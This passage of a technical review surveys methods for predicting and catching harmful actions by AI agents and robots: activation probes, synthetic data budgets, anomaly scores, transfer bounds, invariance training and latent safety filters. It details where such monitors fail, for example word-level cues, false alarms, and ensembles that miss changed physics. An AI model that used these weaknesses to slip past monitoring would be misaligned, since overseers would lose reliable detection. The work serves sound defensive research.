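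A classifier based on word statistics did much worse than the probes on the six datasets, so the probes had learned more than vocabulary. Single words could still mislead them. One probe rated a message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not after the researchers deleted "emergency". The probes also did worse than nearly every other monitor on the mental health posts, and McKenzie and colleagues could not explain why. GPT-4o labelled both the training data and the test data, so part of the high AUC may reflect how GPT-4o labels stakes rather than the stakes themselves. However, people who checked a sample agreed with GPT-4o's labels 87% of the time and with each other only 78% of the time.

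Further training on just 32 real examples from the new environment, half high-stakes and half low-stakes, considerably improved the probes. The synthetic data remained useful even when 256 real examples were available.

### How many synthetic examples to write

Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on 10 to 590 synthetic conversations. Probes for replies that could harm a person and probes for high-stakes situations needed 80 examples to come within 0.06 of the AUC they reached with 590. Probes that judged whether a reply followed the user's instructions needed several hundred.

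The difference came mainly from how well a probe trained on one kind of example worked on other kinds. Within any single kind, such as unjustified refusals or answers that contradict a supplied document, a probe typically needed about 7 to 11 synthetic examples to make half of its eventual improvement. A probe trained on one kind of high-stakes example ranked the other kinds with an AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.86 for harmful replies and 0.80 for instruction-following.

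Checkervarty turns this into a way of budgeting. A developer lists the *K* kinds of harm the predictor should catch, generates some examples of each, trains a probe on each kind and measures its average AUC on the others, *T*. A mixed dataset then needs roughly

*R* = 1 + 2(*K* − 1)(1 − *T*)

times as many examples as a single kind would. If the insurer lists six kinds of harm and *T* is 0.98, *R* is 1.2, so about 12 mixed examples would do the work of 10 examples of one kind. If *T* is 0.80, *R* is 3 and it would take about 30. The formula came within a factor of two of the measured value in 12 of 14 cases with real examples but only 8 of 13 with synthetic ones, so it is a rough guide.

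More synthetic data could not fully replace real data. With 590 detailed synthetic examples, the probes for harmful replies reached an AUC of 0.86 to 0.91, depending on the model that wrote the examples. Probes trained on real examples from the test datasets' own distributions reached at least 0.98. Checkervarty also used real labelled conversations, 290 of them for harmful replies, to decide when to stop training. A developer with no real harmful examples can't do this, so they might get worse results.

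All of these experiments used emails or conversations. *TrajAD* (2026) describes "perturb-and-complete", a method for whole agent runs that introduces an error into a correct run and then continues the run from there. The insurer could take a routine broker run, insert two medical lines into the summary, and let the agent carry on. As with the pairs in ATBench, a predictor could not infer the label from the topic alone, though it might do so by recognizing the scripted error.

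### Learning only what normal looks like

Robotics researchers often have no failures to train on. Causing failures deliberately can damage the robot or its surroundings, and a robot can fail in too many ways to list. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, a system for robots that have learned tasks by imitating people. It learns from successful runs and scores each moment of a new run by how unusual it is.

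The most reliable of their scores uses a neural network that learns to turn observations from successful runs into random noise with a bell-curve distribution. An unfamiliar observation tends to produce an unusually long noise vector, so the score is the vector's squared length. The system raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold that varies during the run. Xu and colleagues set the threshold by conformal prediction, which guarantees a maximum false alarm rate if new successful runs resemble the ones used to set it.

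Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of successful runs that the system leaves alone. With the best score in each setting, the system's balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. These figures are somewhat optimistic because a developer would not know beforehand which score would be best.

The main problem with this approach is that something new can be harmless. When Xu and colleagues moved a camera by 10 centimetres in simulation, the old thresholds still worked. In their tests on real robots, one robot folded a towel that started out crumpled, with an unfamiliar spatula next to it, and another cleaned up a spill with a green towel after training with white and grey ones. With the old thresholds, most of the scores flagged most of the runs, including successful ones. New thresholds based on successful runs in the changed setting helped,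 but someone had to collect those runs first. Some of the false alarms were arguably useful, since robots that succeeded in the changed settings often moved slowly or jerkily.

### Requiring two signs of trouble

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a system meant to reduce false alarms. It raises an alarm only when the robot's observations are unfamiliar and its choice of action is also uncertain.

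FIPER measures unfamiliarity with random network distillation. A neural network learns to reproduce the outputs of a second network, whose weights are random and fixed, on observations from successful runs. Their outputs tend to differ more on new observations than on familiar ones, so the distance between the outputs is the unfamiliarity score. Both networks use the robot's internal summary of its camera images, which leaves out some visual detail that doesn't affect the robot's actions.

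To estimate uncertainty, FIPER samples many short action plans for the same moment and measures their entropy, which is how much they scatter over the possible actions rather than cluster. Variance would be misleading when the robot has two good options. If it could pass an obstacle on either side, for example, its plans may form one tight cluster to the left and another to the right, which gives high variance but low entropy.

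FIPER adds up each score over several recent steps, so one odd image is unlikely to cause an alarm. It raises an alarm only if both totals exceed their thresholds, because an unfamiliar object may not matter if the robot still produces clear plans, and scattered plans in a familiar scene may only reflect variety in the human demonstrations.

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on five tasks, using 50 successful runs for training and calibration in each simulated task and 10 in each real one. When both scores had to exceed their thresholds, the system detected 91% of failures and flagged 35% of successful runs. When either score was enough, it detected every failure but flagged 95% of successful runs. Average balanced accuracy was 78% for FIPER and 69% for FAIL-Detect's score.

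FIPER learns without examples of failure, but its results depend on some choices that needed them. Römer and colleagues chose the type of threshold and the number of steps to add up by comparing results on the test tasks. The thresholds behind the 91% figure also have no guaranteed false alarm rate. With a stricter type that has one, FIPER caught 72% of failures and flagged 16% of successful runs. That 16% is above even the loosest guaranteed limit they used, which was 10%, but the guarantee covers only successful runs from the original environment, and the tests included changed ones. No version guarantees how many failures the system will catch, because that would require failure data.

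### Harm that looks familiar

The same approach works to some extent for language-model agents. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied agents that handled simulated airline and retail customers. They took an agent's activations just before each step of its successful runs and calculated the mean and standard deviation of each dimension. A new step's score is its distance from the mean in standard deviations, and a run's score is the highest score among its steps.

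With 64 successful runs as the reference, this score separated failed from successful runs with an AUC of 0.787. Counting the steps gave 0.716, so part of the score's performance may come from differences in run length. In most of the failed runs, the agent gave up and passed the customer to a person, which is not much like leaking medical data. When Naagarajan and Streif kept only failures without any tool error, the AUC fell to 0.624. They warn that subtle harmful actions may need different signals.

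This approach is likely to miss harms like the broker's email, because every step is routine. The two medical lines would have to change the activations a lot to stand out from the ordinary variation between customers.

Rare failures also make most alarms false. Naagarajan and Streif calculate that if one run in 100 failed and the false alarm rate were 10%, 6% of alarms would be real. They recommend using the score to decide which runs people should review first. They also found that the reference does not transfer cleanly to a new domain and is no longer valid when the agent changes, so the insurer would have to build a new one whenever it switched models.

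A related method can help reviewers find the part of a failed run that needs attention. Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, trained a model on 100 successful agent runs to predict how the agent's activations change from step to step. In a failed run, the steps whose activations differ most from the prediction are the likely causes. The method found those steps better than the prompted language models they tested, including on runs from another dataset, but someone must already know that the run failed.

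### Choosing a method

The number of harmful examples matters more than their share of the data. *ADBench* (2022), a benchmark for anomaly detection, varied the percentage of anomalies that were labelled, but 10% could mean two examples in one dataset and hundreds in another. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) found that the total number of labelled anomalies largely determined which method worked best. Methods that used labels improved quickly as that number grew, while the best methods without labels hardly improved.

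*Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) puts the crossover at about five to seven recorded failures. Methods that learned from labelled failures did badly with three or fewer. Each failure was a separate incident, however many readings it contained. Likewise, ten prefixes of one harmful run would count as one example for the insurer.

These experiments used industrial and time-series data, so the crossover for agents could be elsewhere. Probes on a frozen language model may need fewer examples, since Tyagi and Heimersheim's gained from extra negatives with 1 to 10 positives. On the other hand, Naagarajan and Streif found that a probe trained on labelled failures did worse than their distance score. A reasonable working rule for an environment that will stay much the same is as follows:

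- With no harmful runs, write synthetic examples of every kind of harm that staff can describe, and use a model of normal runs to choose further runs for review.
- With one to four, train a weighted, regularised probe on them and all the harmless runs, add about as many synthetic examples as there are real ones, and keep the model of normal runs as a second check.
- With five to a few dozen separate incidents, rely mainly on the weighted probe, and add synthetic examples for kinds of harm that the real ones don't cover.

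If the environment is likely to change, the insurer should rely less on the extra harmless runs from the old one, since their benefit largely disappeared when Tyagi and Heimersheim moved from email to text messages. Synthetic examples should then cover the new tasks and tools as well as the known kinds of harm. If the insurer can label more runs, they should come from the new environment, since even 32 examples from the new setting helped McKenzie and colleagues. A model of normal runs needs harmless runs from the new environment before its alarms are informative. In the robot experiments 10 to 50 were enough, but someone at the insurer would have to read each run closely enough to notice two lines about medical claims.

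## Choosing training environments so that the predictor transfers

Suppose the insurer plans to extend its agent to new branches and can label 600 more runs first. It could take 300 from each of two branches or 50 from each of twelve. Using twelve branches gives much more evidence about whether email footers have anything to do with harm, because each branch has its own footer and more runs with the same footer add little.

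*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) distinguishes three meanings of "scaling" the training data of language-model agents. Adding trajectories repeats the same tasks under the same rules, such as writing more emails to brokers. Adding tasks introduces new goals under the same rules, such as writing claims letters with the same tools. Adding environments changes the rules, for example by using a different file system with its own permissions. A predictor can learn what stays the same when the rules change only from new environments.

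### A bound on the error in a new environment

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out what limits a predictor's error in an environment it did not learn from. Let *S* be the source environment, which supplied the training data, and *T* the target environment, where the predictor will work. Let *h* be a predictor from some class *H*, such as all linear probes on one model's activations. Leaving out a correction for finite samples, the bound is

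ε<sub>*T*</sub>(*h*) ≤ ε<sub>*S*</sub>(*h*) + ½*d*(*S*, *T*) + λ.

The source error ε<sub>*S*</sub>(*h*) is the share of runs that *h* gets wrong in the training environment. Ordinary training reduces only this term.

The divergence *d*(*S*, *T*) is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of predictors in *H*, between how often the pair disagrees in *S* and how often it disagrees in *T*. At the insurer, a probe that responds to medical details and a probe that responds to the footer might disagree on 2% of runs in the old branches and 30% in a new one. Half the divergence is then at least 0.28. The old runs provide almost no evidence for choosing between the probes, even though the choice matters a great deal in the new branch.

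A developer can estimate divergence without harm labels by training a classifier to tell old runs from new ones. If its error rate is *e* on equal numbers of each, the estimate is 2(1 − 2*e*), so random guessing gives 0 and a 10% error rate gives 1.6. The estimate is only a lower limit on the divergence in the bound, because it uses single predictors instead of pairs and a better classifier may exist.

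The last term, λ, is the error of the best joint predictor, meaning the smallest value of ε<sub>*S*</sub> + ε<sub>*T*</sub> that any one predictor in *H* can achieve. It is large when no predictor in *H* is accurate in both environments. For example, suppose that 30% of emails contain a home address both before and after the new rule against sending home addresses. A predictor that sees only the email must give it the same label before and after the rule, so it is wrong about each of those emails in one environment or the other, and λ is at least 0.3.

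Measuring λ requires labels from the target, because λ includes an error rate there. Unlabelled runs can't be used to estimate it, since the emails look identical under both rules. Ben-David and colleagues point out that a developer with enough target labels to estimate λ accurately would not need to adapt a predictor from elsewhere. In their experiments, which classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative, they assumed λ was negligible. That assumption is reasonable for reviews, since words of praise mean much the same for books and kitchenware, but it is much riskier for harm, where the rules differ between deployments.

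The bound shows what matters for transfer, but it is too loose to forecast the error. When the training reviews were about books or DVDs and the target reviews were about clothing, the distance term alone was well over a half. Still, error was higher for more distant product types, as the theory predicts. The bound also concerns overall error, so when harm is rare, even a tight bound would barely constrain recall.

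A version of the bound for several sources shows why variety helps. It replaces *S* with a weighted mixture of the training environments, which can resemble the target more closely than any single environment does. For example, a new branch that keeps half its files on paper may resemble a mixture of paper and electronic branches more than it resembles either kind alone. But a single predictor then has to do well on both the mixture and the target. More runs from the same branch reduce the sampling error but not the divergence or λ.

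### How many environments

In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) ask how many environments, rather than data points, a learner must see before its error is acceptable in nearly all other environments from the same family. They assume that environments are drawn at random from the family and that at least one predictor in the class has acceptable error in all of them.

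The number of training environments a learner needs depends on how independently predictors can succeed and fail in different environments. Suppose that, however a group of environments is split in two, some predictor does well on one part and clearly badly on the other. Then success in some of these environments implies nothing about the others. The size of the largest such group determines the number needed, up to logarithmic factors. Dwork and colleagues prove that this size grows at most roughly in proportion to the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of predictors is. For a linear probe with 8,192 weights, that upper bound is in the thousands. The largest group can be far smaller, and it contains just one environment if all the environments are sufficiently alike.

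Their algorithm minimises the worst error in any training environment instead of the average, because an average error of 25% could mean that the predictor is always wrong in a quarter of environments and always right in the rest. The assumption that environments are drawn at random is harder for the insurer to meet. If its next branch is its first abroad, the twelve domestic branches are not a random sample from any population that includes the new one.

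### Evidence that variety matters more than quantity

The clearest experiments concern robots learning to do tasks, not models learning to predict harm, so they support the principle more than any particular number. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) varied the number of settings and objects in the training data, and the number of human demonstrations of each. Performance in new settings rose steadily with the number of setting-and-object pairs, while extra demonstrations of the same pairs soon stopped helping. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) summarises the figures, which show that the benefit of extra demonstrations levelled off at about 50 per pair, whether there were 8, 16 or 32 pairs. A robot trained in 32 settings, with one object in each and 50 demonstrations per pair, succeeded about 90% of the time with new objects in new settings.

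*HubEgo-100K* describes another study in which researchers kept the number of training samples fixed and raised the number of locations from 3 to 104. Performance in unseen homes generally improved, and the robot trained in 104 locations performed almost as well as one trained in the test homes. The gain must have come from the variety of locations, since the amount of data stayed the same.

The training environments have to vary in the respect that will change when the predictor is used. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), a robot practiced with one object in up to 16 scenes, which raised its success in unseen scenes by 36.5 percentage points under the better of two training methods. With unseen objects, both methods at first left the robot worse than before the extra practice, and only one recovered as scenes were added. Practicing with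 more objects eventually helped with new ones, though even the better method needed eight objects to overtake the original robot. Similarly, training on twelve branches that share a file system may prepare the insurer's predictor for a thirteenth branch but not for a new file system.

*EnvFactory* (2026) trained tool-using language-model agents on 50, 75 and 85 simulated environments and found that performance on unseen tasks rose with each increase. The gain from 75 to 85 was smaller than the gain from 50 to 75, as one would expect from adding 10 environments instead of 25, but the paper takes it as a sign of diminishing returns.

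### New maps and new levels

Kenton and colleagues ran an early test of whether an agent's ability to avoid a danger carries over to new environments. Each environment was a 5×5 grid containing an agent, a goal and one cell of lava, and only the layout changed. Reaching the lava counted as a catastrophe, while running out of time after 50 steps was an acceptable failure. The researchers trained deep Q-networks until their performance on the training maps stopped improving, then tested them on new maps. Even agents trained on 1,000 maps walked into lava on some of the new ones. In earlier work on similar grids, agents trained on 10,000 maps had generalised perfectly.

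Adding a catastrophe classifier reduced catastrophes on new maps. The classifier worked much like the Blocker of Saunders and colleagues, but it learned from catastrophes recorded during training instead of a person's decisions. When it blocked an action, the agent tried its next choice. However, when trained on more than 100 maps, agents with the classifier solved fewer new maps than agents without it. Kenton and colleagues suspect that false alarms were the reason.

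They also trained nine networks from different random starting points and averaged their estimates of each action's value. This reduced catastrophes too, because networks that give similar estimates on familiar maps often make different errors on unfamiliar ones. In one example, the averaged estimates kept the agent out of lava that a single network's estimates would have led it into.

The results were worse in CoinRun, a platform game in which an agent runs and jumps towards a coin. Kenton and colleagues removed every hazard except lava and trained five agents on each of several sets of 10 to 200 levels. Combining the five agents' choices, by vote or by averaging, hardly reduced catastrophes on new levels. A likely reason is that in CoinRun the agent jumps a few steps before it lands in the lava and cannot change course in the air, whereas on the grid the fatal move is the last one before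 the lava.

The five agents were more useful for prediction. The researchers scored each moment by a weighted sum of the mean and standard deviation of the agents' estimates of future reward. The standard deviation measures how much the agents disagree. They tested the score on 1,000 new levels. For agents trained on 10 levels, including the disagreement improved predictions of a catastrophe one step ahead. It helped much less with predictions ten steps ahead, and less when the agents had trained on more levels. A one-step warning will often come too late to prevent the catastrophe, because the agent is already falling.

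### Failure detectors on unseen robot tasks

A modern counterpart is SAFE (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025), a failure detector for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. These models succeed on 80 to 90% of attempts at familiar tasks but often only 30 to 60% at new ones, so a detector trained on familiar tasks has to work on new tasks, where failures are more common.

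SAFE is a probe, a network of one or two layers that reads the robot model's last internal features at each moment and outputs a score. The system raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold that varies during the run. In the version that did best on unseen tasks, the score is a running total of evidence of trouble. Training needs only a success or failure label for each run. Gu and colleagues kept the network small and penalised large weights to limit overfitting to the training tasks.

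The SAFE paper divided tasks into seen and unseen groups, trained only on seen tasks and chose all settings by performance on held-back runs of those tasks. Averaged over four combinations of robot model and simulator, SAFE's AUC was 0.814 on seen tasks and 0.780 on unseen ones. The paper compared SAFE with a score based on Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much each feature normally varies. The score is a run's distance from past successes minus its distance from past failures. Its AUC was almost as high as SAFE's on seen tasks, at 0.803, but fell to 0.675 on unseen ones.

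These averages make the gap between the two methods look more certain than it is. One of the simulators had only four tasks per robot, so each split left just one unseen. In that simulator, the distance score averaged 0.528 on unseen tasks, with a standard deviation of 0.32 across splits. Without that simulator, the averages on unseen tasks are 0.757 for SAFE and 0.723 for the distance score. The other simulator had three unseen tasks out of ten, and the real-robot test had three out of thirteen.

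On the real robot, SAFE did better on seen tasks than in simulation, but much worse on unseen tasks. Gu and colleagues suggest that the real tasks and their failures were more diverse. In one simulation, failed runs of different tasks produced similar internal features, but on the real robot the features of successful and failed runs were not clearly separated.

*ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) retested SAFE using only the first quarter of each run, when a warning is most useful. The paper's own detector uses the size of the planned movements, how much each new plan differs from the previous one, and a description of the task. It does not use the robot model's internal features. The table gives AUC, with the retest averaged over the four settings that had both seen and unseen tasks.

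| Detector and test | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE, simulation | 0.814 | 0.780 |
| Mahalanobis distance, simulation | 0.803 | 0.675 |
| SAFE, real robot | 0.868 | 0.642 |
| Mahalanobis distance, real robot | 0.755 | 0.539 |
| SAFE, first quarter of run, simulation | 0.765 | 0.648 |
| ActProbe, first quarter of run, simulation | 0.760 | 0.738 |

The two detectors perform about equally well on seen tasks and differ only on unseen ones. Huang and colleagues think that internal features mix the scene's appearance with the robot's behaviour, so a probe partly learns what the scene looks like. Their results fit this explanation, but their detector also differs from SAFE in other ways.

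Gu and colleagues did not test whether SAFE transfers to a different robot, or from simulation to reality. Huang and colleagues tested both at once by training detectors on a simulated arm and using them on a real humanoid picking up a pear and a milk carton. Over 24 attempts, SAFE was right 5 times and ActProbe 11 times. Neither transferred usefully, because the better of two trivial detectors, one that always raises an alarm and one that never does, would have been right at least 12 times.

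One way to get more variety without new robots or buildings is to change the existing tasks. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) added distracting objects and clutter to scenes, reworded instructions, and ran the robot again, because it may behave differently after these changes and the old success or failure label may no longer apply. Adding these runs to SAFE's training data raised its average F1 under changed conditions in all four settings. For one model on a real robot, F1 rose from 0.41 to 0.58, but always predicting failure would have scored 0.73. The new runs also increased the number of failures in training from 27 to 53, so some of the gain may have come from more failures rather than more variety.

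The insurer could do something similar by rerunning old requests with different wording, file formats and language models. It should try to get both harmful and harmless runs from each variation, so that the predictor doesn't learn to predict harm from the file format, as it could from the footer.

### Training for features that stay stable

Varied training environments help only if the training method makes use of the variation. Pooled training, the ordinary method, combines the data from all environments and minimises the average loss, so the predictor can still rely on a footer that predicts harm in most of the data. Invariance methods are designed to prevent this by favouring features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment. The best known, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), looks for features for which the same classifier works best in every training environment.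 IRM requires the developer to sort the data into environments first.

Majumdar (2025), in *Deceptive Risk Minimization*, proposes a method that needs only the order in which the data arrived. An encoder turns each record into features, and a classifier predicts the label from them. Training minimises

*L* + *wD*,

where *L* is the average prediction loss, *D* measures how much the features appear to change over time, and *w* sets the balance. The "deception" is that the features should hide any change from a detector looking for one. The program calculates *D* as follows:

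1. For each record, find the distance from its features to those of the most similar other record so far.
2. Rank the newest distance among all the distances so far, as a fraction between 0 and 1. If nothing is changing, these fractions scatter evenly.
3. Place imaginary bets that the fractions will not scatter evenly. The winnings stay small if nothing is changing and grow quickly if something is. *D* is their average over the sequence.

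When a feature's relation to the label may change, the program compares each record only with others that have the same label. It also uses smooth approximations to the ranking, so training can gradually adjust the encoder to reduce *D*.

Majumdar's simplest example has two numbers in each record. The sign of the first gives the correct label 75% of the time, in both training and test data. The second agrees with the label every time at the start of the training data, 70% of the time by the end, and only 10% of the time in the test environment. A classifier that relies on the second number is right about 85% of the time in training and 10% in the test, while one that relies on the first is right 75% of the time in both. Pooled training leads the classifier to rely on the second number because that gives a lower loss. But among records with the same label, the second number drifts, so keeping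 it in the features raises *D*. If *w* is large enough, the encoder reaches a lower total loss by dropping it. In Majumdar's main experiment, the method's accuracy on the test data was close to 75%. The encoder would drop the footer for the same reason if it appeared on nearly all harmful runs in January and on fewer by June.

The method's test accuracy depends heavily on its settings. When Majumdar varied them, average test accuracy ranged from 51% to 72%, compared with 63% in the main experiment. Training accuracy did not help in choosing the settings. One choice of *w* gave 74% accuracy in training and 57% in the test, while another gave 67% and 72%. A developer without labels from a changed environment could therefore easily pick the worse one.

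### What stability in training assumes about the next environment

A feature that was stable in training may not be stable later. In another of Majumdar's experiments, a robot learned to place a block in a bowl while the amounts of blue and green in the table and bowl colours varied. The method still worked when blue and green changed more than they had in training. But Majumdar points out that features that ignore blue and green but respond to red would also pass the detector, and they would fail when the red changed.

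Even the right kind of variation may be too small. Suppose the training bowls have a green value of 0.1 or 0.2 and a blue value of 0.5 or 0.4, and the tables have the reverse. The rule "a bowl has green below 0.3 and blue above 0.3" works for all of them, and its output never drifts, but it fails on a bowl with green at 0.9 and blue at 0.1. Majumdar, who gives this example, still recommends covering as many kinds of variation as possible, even if the changes are small.

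If harmful runs become more common while the insurer is collecting data, features that reveal harm will drift too, and the version of the method that ignores labels would penalise those features. The version that compares records within each label avoids this, but it needs enough records with each label to show a drift. Majumdar's example had 2,000 records divided about equally between two labels, whereas five harmful runs are too few.

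Invariance methods also assume that the stable relation between features and harm will continue to hold. A new privacy rule breaks that relation, however stable it was before, so these methods cannot remove the λ term in Ben-David and colleagues' bound, which is the lowest combined error a single predictor can achieve on the old and new environments.

### Whether invariance methods beat pooled training

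Training methods designed to help a predictor transfer mostly do no better than pooled training, which simply combines the data from all training environments, or they do only a little better. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) collects several such findings. In one from 2021, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested many methods on DomainBed, a standard set of image-classification problems with held-out environments, and none beat carefully tuned pooled training by more than 1% on average. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) found that, on phone sensor data, no alternative training objective was significantly better than pooled training in either of two kinds of test, and several were significantly worse in one of them. Attempts to close the performance gap between datasets for malicious-prompt classifiers have also failed.

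Some methods have done better than pooled training. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) presents a method that favours changes to the model that help in all training environments at once. It beat pooled training on every real dataset tested from DomainBed, but the researchers chose each method's settings using data from the test environment, which a developer would not normally have. *Semantic Data Augmentation Enhanced Invariant Risk Minimization for Medical Image Domain Generalization* (2025) reports that IRM and a related method improved significantly on pooled training for medical images. None of these comparisons involved harm predictors or very rare positive examples. A developer should probably start with pooled data from varied environments and adopt an invariance method only if it does better in environments held out of training.

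Pooled training has a known weakness when the same record deserves different labels in different environments. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* proves that a predictor can then do better if its input also identifies the environment a record came from. For the insurer, a branch number would be useless as an input, since the new branch's number would not appear in the training data. The branch's written rules on disclosure would be more useful, because the predictor could learn from the old branches how a rule about home addresses changes the label. The same email under two different rules would then be two different inputs, and one predictor could in principle label both correctly.

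## Predicting harm in states the data never covered

The insurer's agent will eventually do something that no training run contains, however many branches the insurer samples, and a classifier can only compare the new run with old ones. The developer can instead use a world model to predict what could happen next, then check those predictions for harm. Robotics researchers have taken this idea furthest. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) introduced latent safety filters for harms that are easy to see but hard to define as a rule, such as a robot spilling sweets from an open bag.

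### Checking predicted futures

A latent safety filter has four learned parts. An encoder compresses camera images and other sensor readings into a list of numbers, the code (researchers call it the latent state). A world model *f* predicts the next code from the current code *z* and an action *a*. A margin function ℓ, trained on images that people have labelled, gives a code a negative number if it shows a failure and a positive number if it doesn't. The safety value *V* is the lowest margin the robot will meet from now on if it always takes the best available action:

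*V*(*z*) = min{ℓ(*z*), max<sub>*a*</sub> *V*(*f*(*z*, *a*))}.

The maximum picks the best action. The minimum keeps the worst margin along the way, so a later recovery cannot cancel an earlier spill. If *V* is negative, the robot will fail whatever it does. Before each action, the filter calculates *V* for the predicted next code. If the result is below a threshold, the filter replaces the action with the one that has the highest value.

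Suppose a bag can be level, tipping or spilled, with margins of 1, 0.5 and −1. The tipping bag has a positive margin because nothing has fallen out yet. From level, holding still keeps the bag level and a hard pull tips it. From tipping, every action leads to a spill, and a spill is permanent. Setting each value equal to its margin and then applying the formula until nothing changes gives:

- spilled: min{−1, −1} = −1
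- tipping: min{0.5, −1} = −1
- level: min{1, max(1, −1)} = 1

The filter therefore lets the robot hold the bag still but blocks the hard pull, even though the pull leads to a state where nothing has spilled. Real codes contain hundreds of numbers or more, so researchers approximate *V* by reinforcement learning on predicted runs.

A failure can become unavoidable before it happens, and detecting that point can provide a useful warning. In one simulated run, a robot reaching for a green block knocked over two red ones. The margin function flagged only step 28, when the red blocks had fallen, but the safety value turned negative at step 14, when they began to tip. Across 50 trials, the filter reduced the share with a fallen red block from 36% to 20% and raised the share with a safe lift of the green block from 64% to 80%.

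### Safe outcomes that never happen

The filter depends on the world model's predictions. Suppose the training data contain no hard pulls. The world model may then predict that a tipping bag returns to level, the most common state in the data. The value of tipping is then min{0.5, 1} = 0.5, and the filter allows the pull. The calculation is correct given that prediction, but a real bag can spill. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect solution would protect the robot only "in its representation of the world".

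*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows this happening with a simulated car that had to avoid two danger zones. The training data included no runs that entered one of them. When the world model predicted a run into that zone, its prediction showed the car jumping to a safe position elsewhere. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) reports similar errors in a world model trained on 200 simulated tasks. Given an unfamiliar maze, for example, the model might put the agent and goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from its training data. Such errors were concentrated in situations that the training data rarely covered.

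Gaps in the data can also make a filter too cautious. Nakamura and colleagues trained a world model on data from a car that only drove straight or turned left. The resulting filter classified a state as unsafe whenever avoiding the obstacle required a right turn.

### Treating disagreement as danger

Seo and colleagues' system, UNISafe, treats unfamiliar predictions as failures. It trains an ensemble, several networks that each predict the next code, and uses their disagreement as a warning, much as Kenton and colleagues did with their agents in CoinRun. If *u* is the disagreement about a transition and ε is the most that still counts as familiar, the new margin is

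min{ℓ(*z*), κ(ε − *u*)},

where κ is a positive constant. In the bag example, the networks would probably disagree about the hard pull, since none of them has seen one. If κ(ε − *u*) is −0.3, the value of tipping is at most −0.3 and the filter blocks the pull again.

Some events are unpredictable no matter how much data there is, and UNISafe is designed not to count these as unfamiliar. Each network predicts a range of outcomes, and *u* is the spread of all the ranges combined minus the average spread within each range. The researchers set ε by conformal prediction, using familiar runs held out of training.

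In one test, the training data consisted of 1,000 car runs that never entered the danger zone. UNISafe flagged 95% of the unsafe states and 7% of the safe ones. Raising ε by 0.3 cut recall from 95% to 43%. A method that ignored the action and checked only whether the predicted code looked familiar had a recall of 56%, as one would expect if the world model replaces unfamiliar outcomes with familiar ones.

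A harder task was to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. Over 1,000 starting positions, the robot failed in 41% of runs without a filter, 30% with an ordinary latent safety filter and 20% with UNISafe. It succeeded in 58%, 68% and 72% of runs, respectively. But UNISafe overrode the robot 38% of the time, compared with 7% for the ordinary filter, and left 8% of runs unfinished instead of 1%. A version of UNISafe that did not separate unfamiliarity from ordinary randomness failed slightly less often, in 18% of runs, but left 28% unfinished.

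### When the whole ensemble is wrong

Disagreement between the networks is less reliable when the world model predicts many steps ahead. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) tested 50-step predictions that started from unfamiliar states in four simulated tasks. Disagreement was high at first but soon fell to normal levels, while the error in the predicted body positions kept growing. The predictions had apparently drifted back towards familiar codes, where the networks agree. The predictions also overestimated the rewards the agent would earn.

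Disagreement can also fail after a single step if the physics changes. A slippery floor is a concept shift for a world model, since the same state and action now lead to a different next state. *Nothing to Disagree About* (Khan and Šiljak, 2026) tested this with a simulated robot that pushes a T-shaped block. When the floor became slippery, the error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.79 times its usual level, while disagreement fell to 0.77 times its usual level. An alarm based on disagreement went off on 5% of unchanged runs but only 2% of slippery ones. Changing the lighting, which had no effect on the physics, raised disagreement by 13%, more than any physical change did.

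The networks could not respond to the new physics because they barely used the block's motion. Each received three successive frames, but replacing the two earlier frames with copies of the current one hardly changed its error. Every training run had the same friction, so the networks could fit the data without learning how friction affects motion. Khan and Šiljak therefore doubt that a more varied ensemble would help. They tested only one task with three lightly trained networks, but a fully trained model from other researchers also did not use the motion.

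Their results do support a narrower use of disagreement, which is to predict the error one step ahead under familiar conditions. Its rank correlation with that error was 0.56, but the correlation fell to 0.22 by 15 steps. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports a similar limit for a related model. For that model, the correlation was 0.68 when a policy for the task chose the actions and 0.03, indistinguishable from zero, when the actions were random.

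### Learning from prediction errors

A filter can instead measure how wrong the world model has recently been. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, compare each predicted code with the code the encoder produces from the next observation. The distance between them is the prediction error. Recent errors set a radius *r*, which grows when errors exceed it too often. The filter then uses the lowest safety value within that distance of the next predicted code *ẑ*:

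*V̄*(*ẑ*) = min *V*(*z*) over all *z* with ‖*z* − *ẑ*‖ ≤ *r*.

When the world model is accurate, *r* is small and *V̄* is close to *V*. *r* is larger when the model is inaccurate, so the filter accounts for worse possibilities and intervenes sooner. A cap on *r* excludes codes too far from the prediction.

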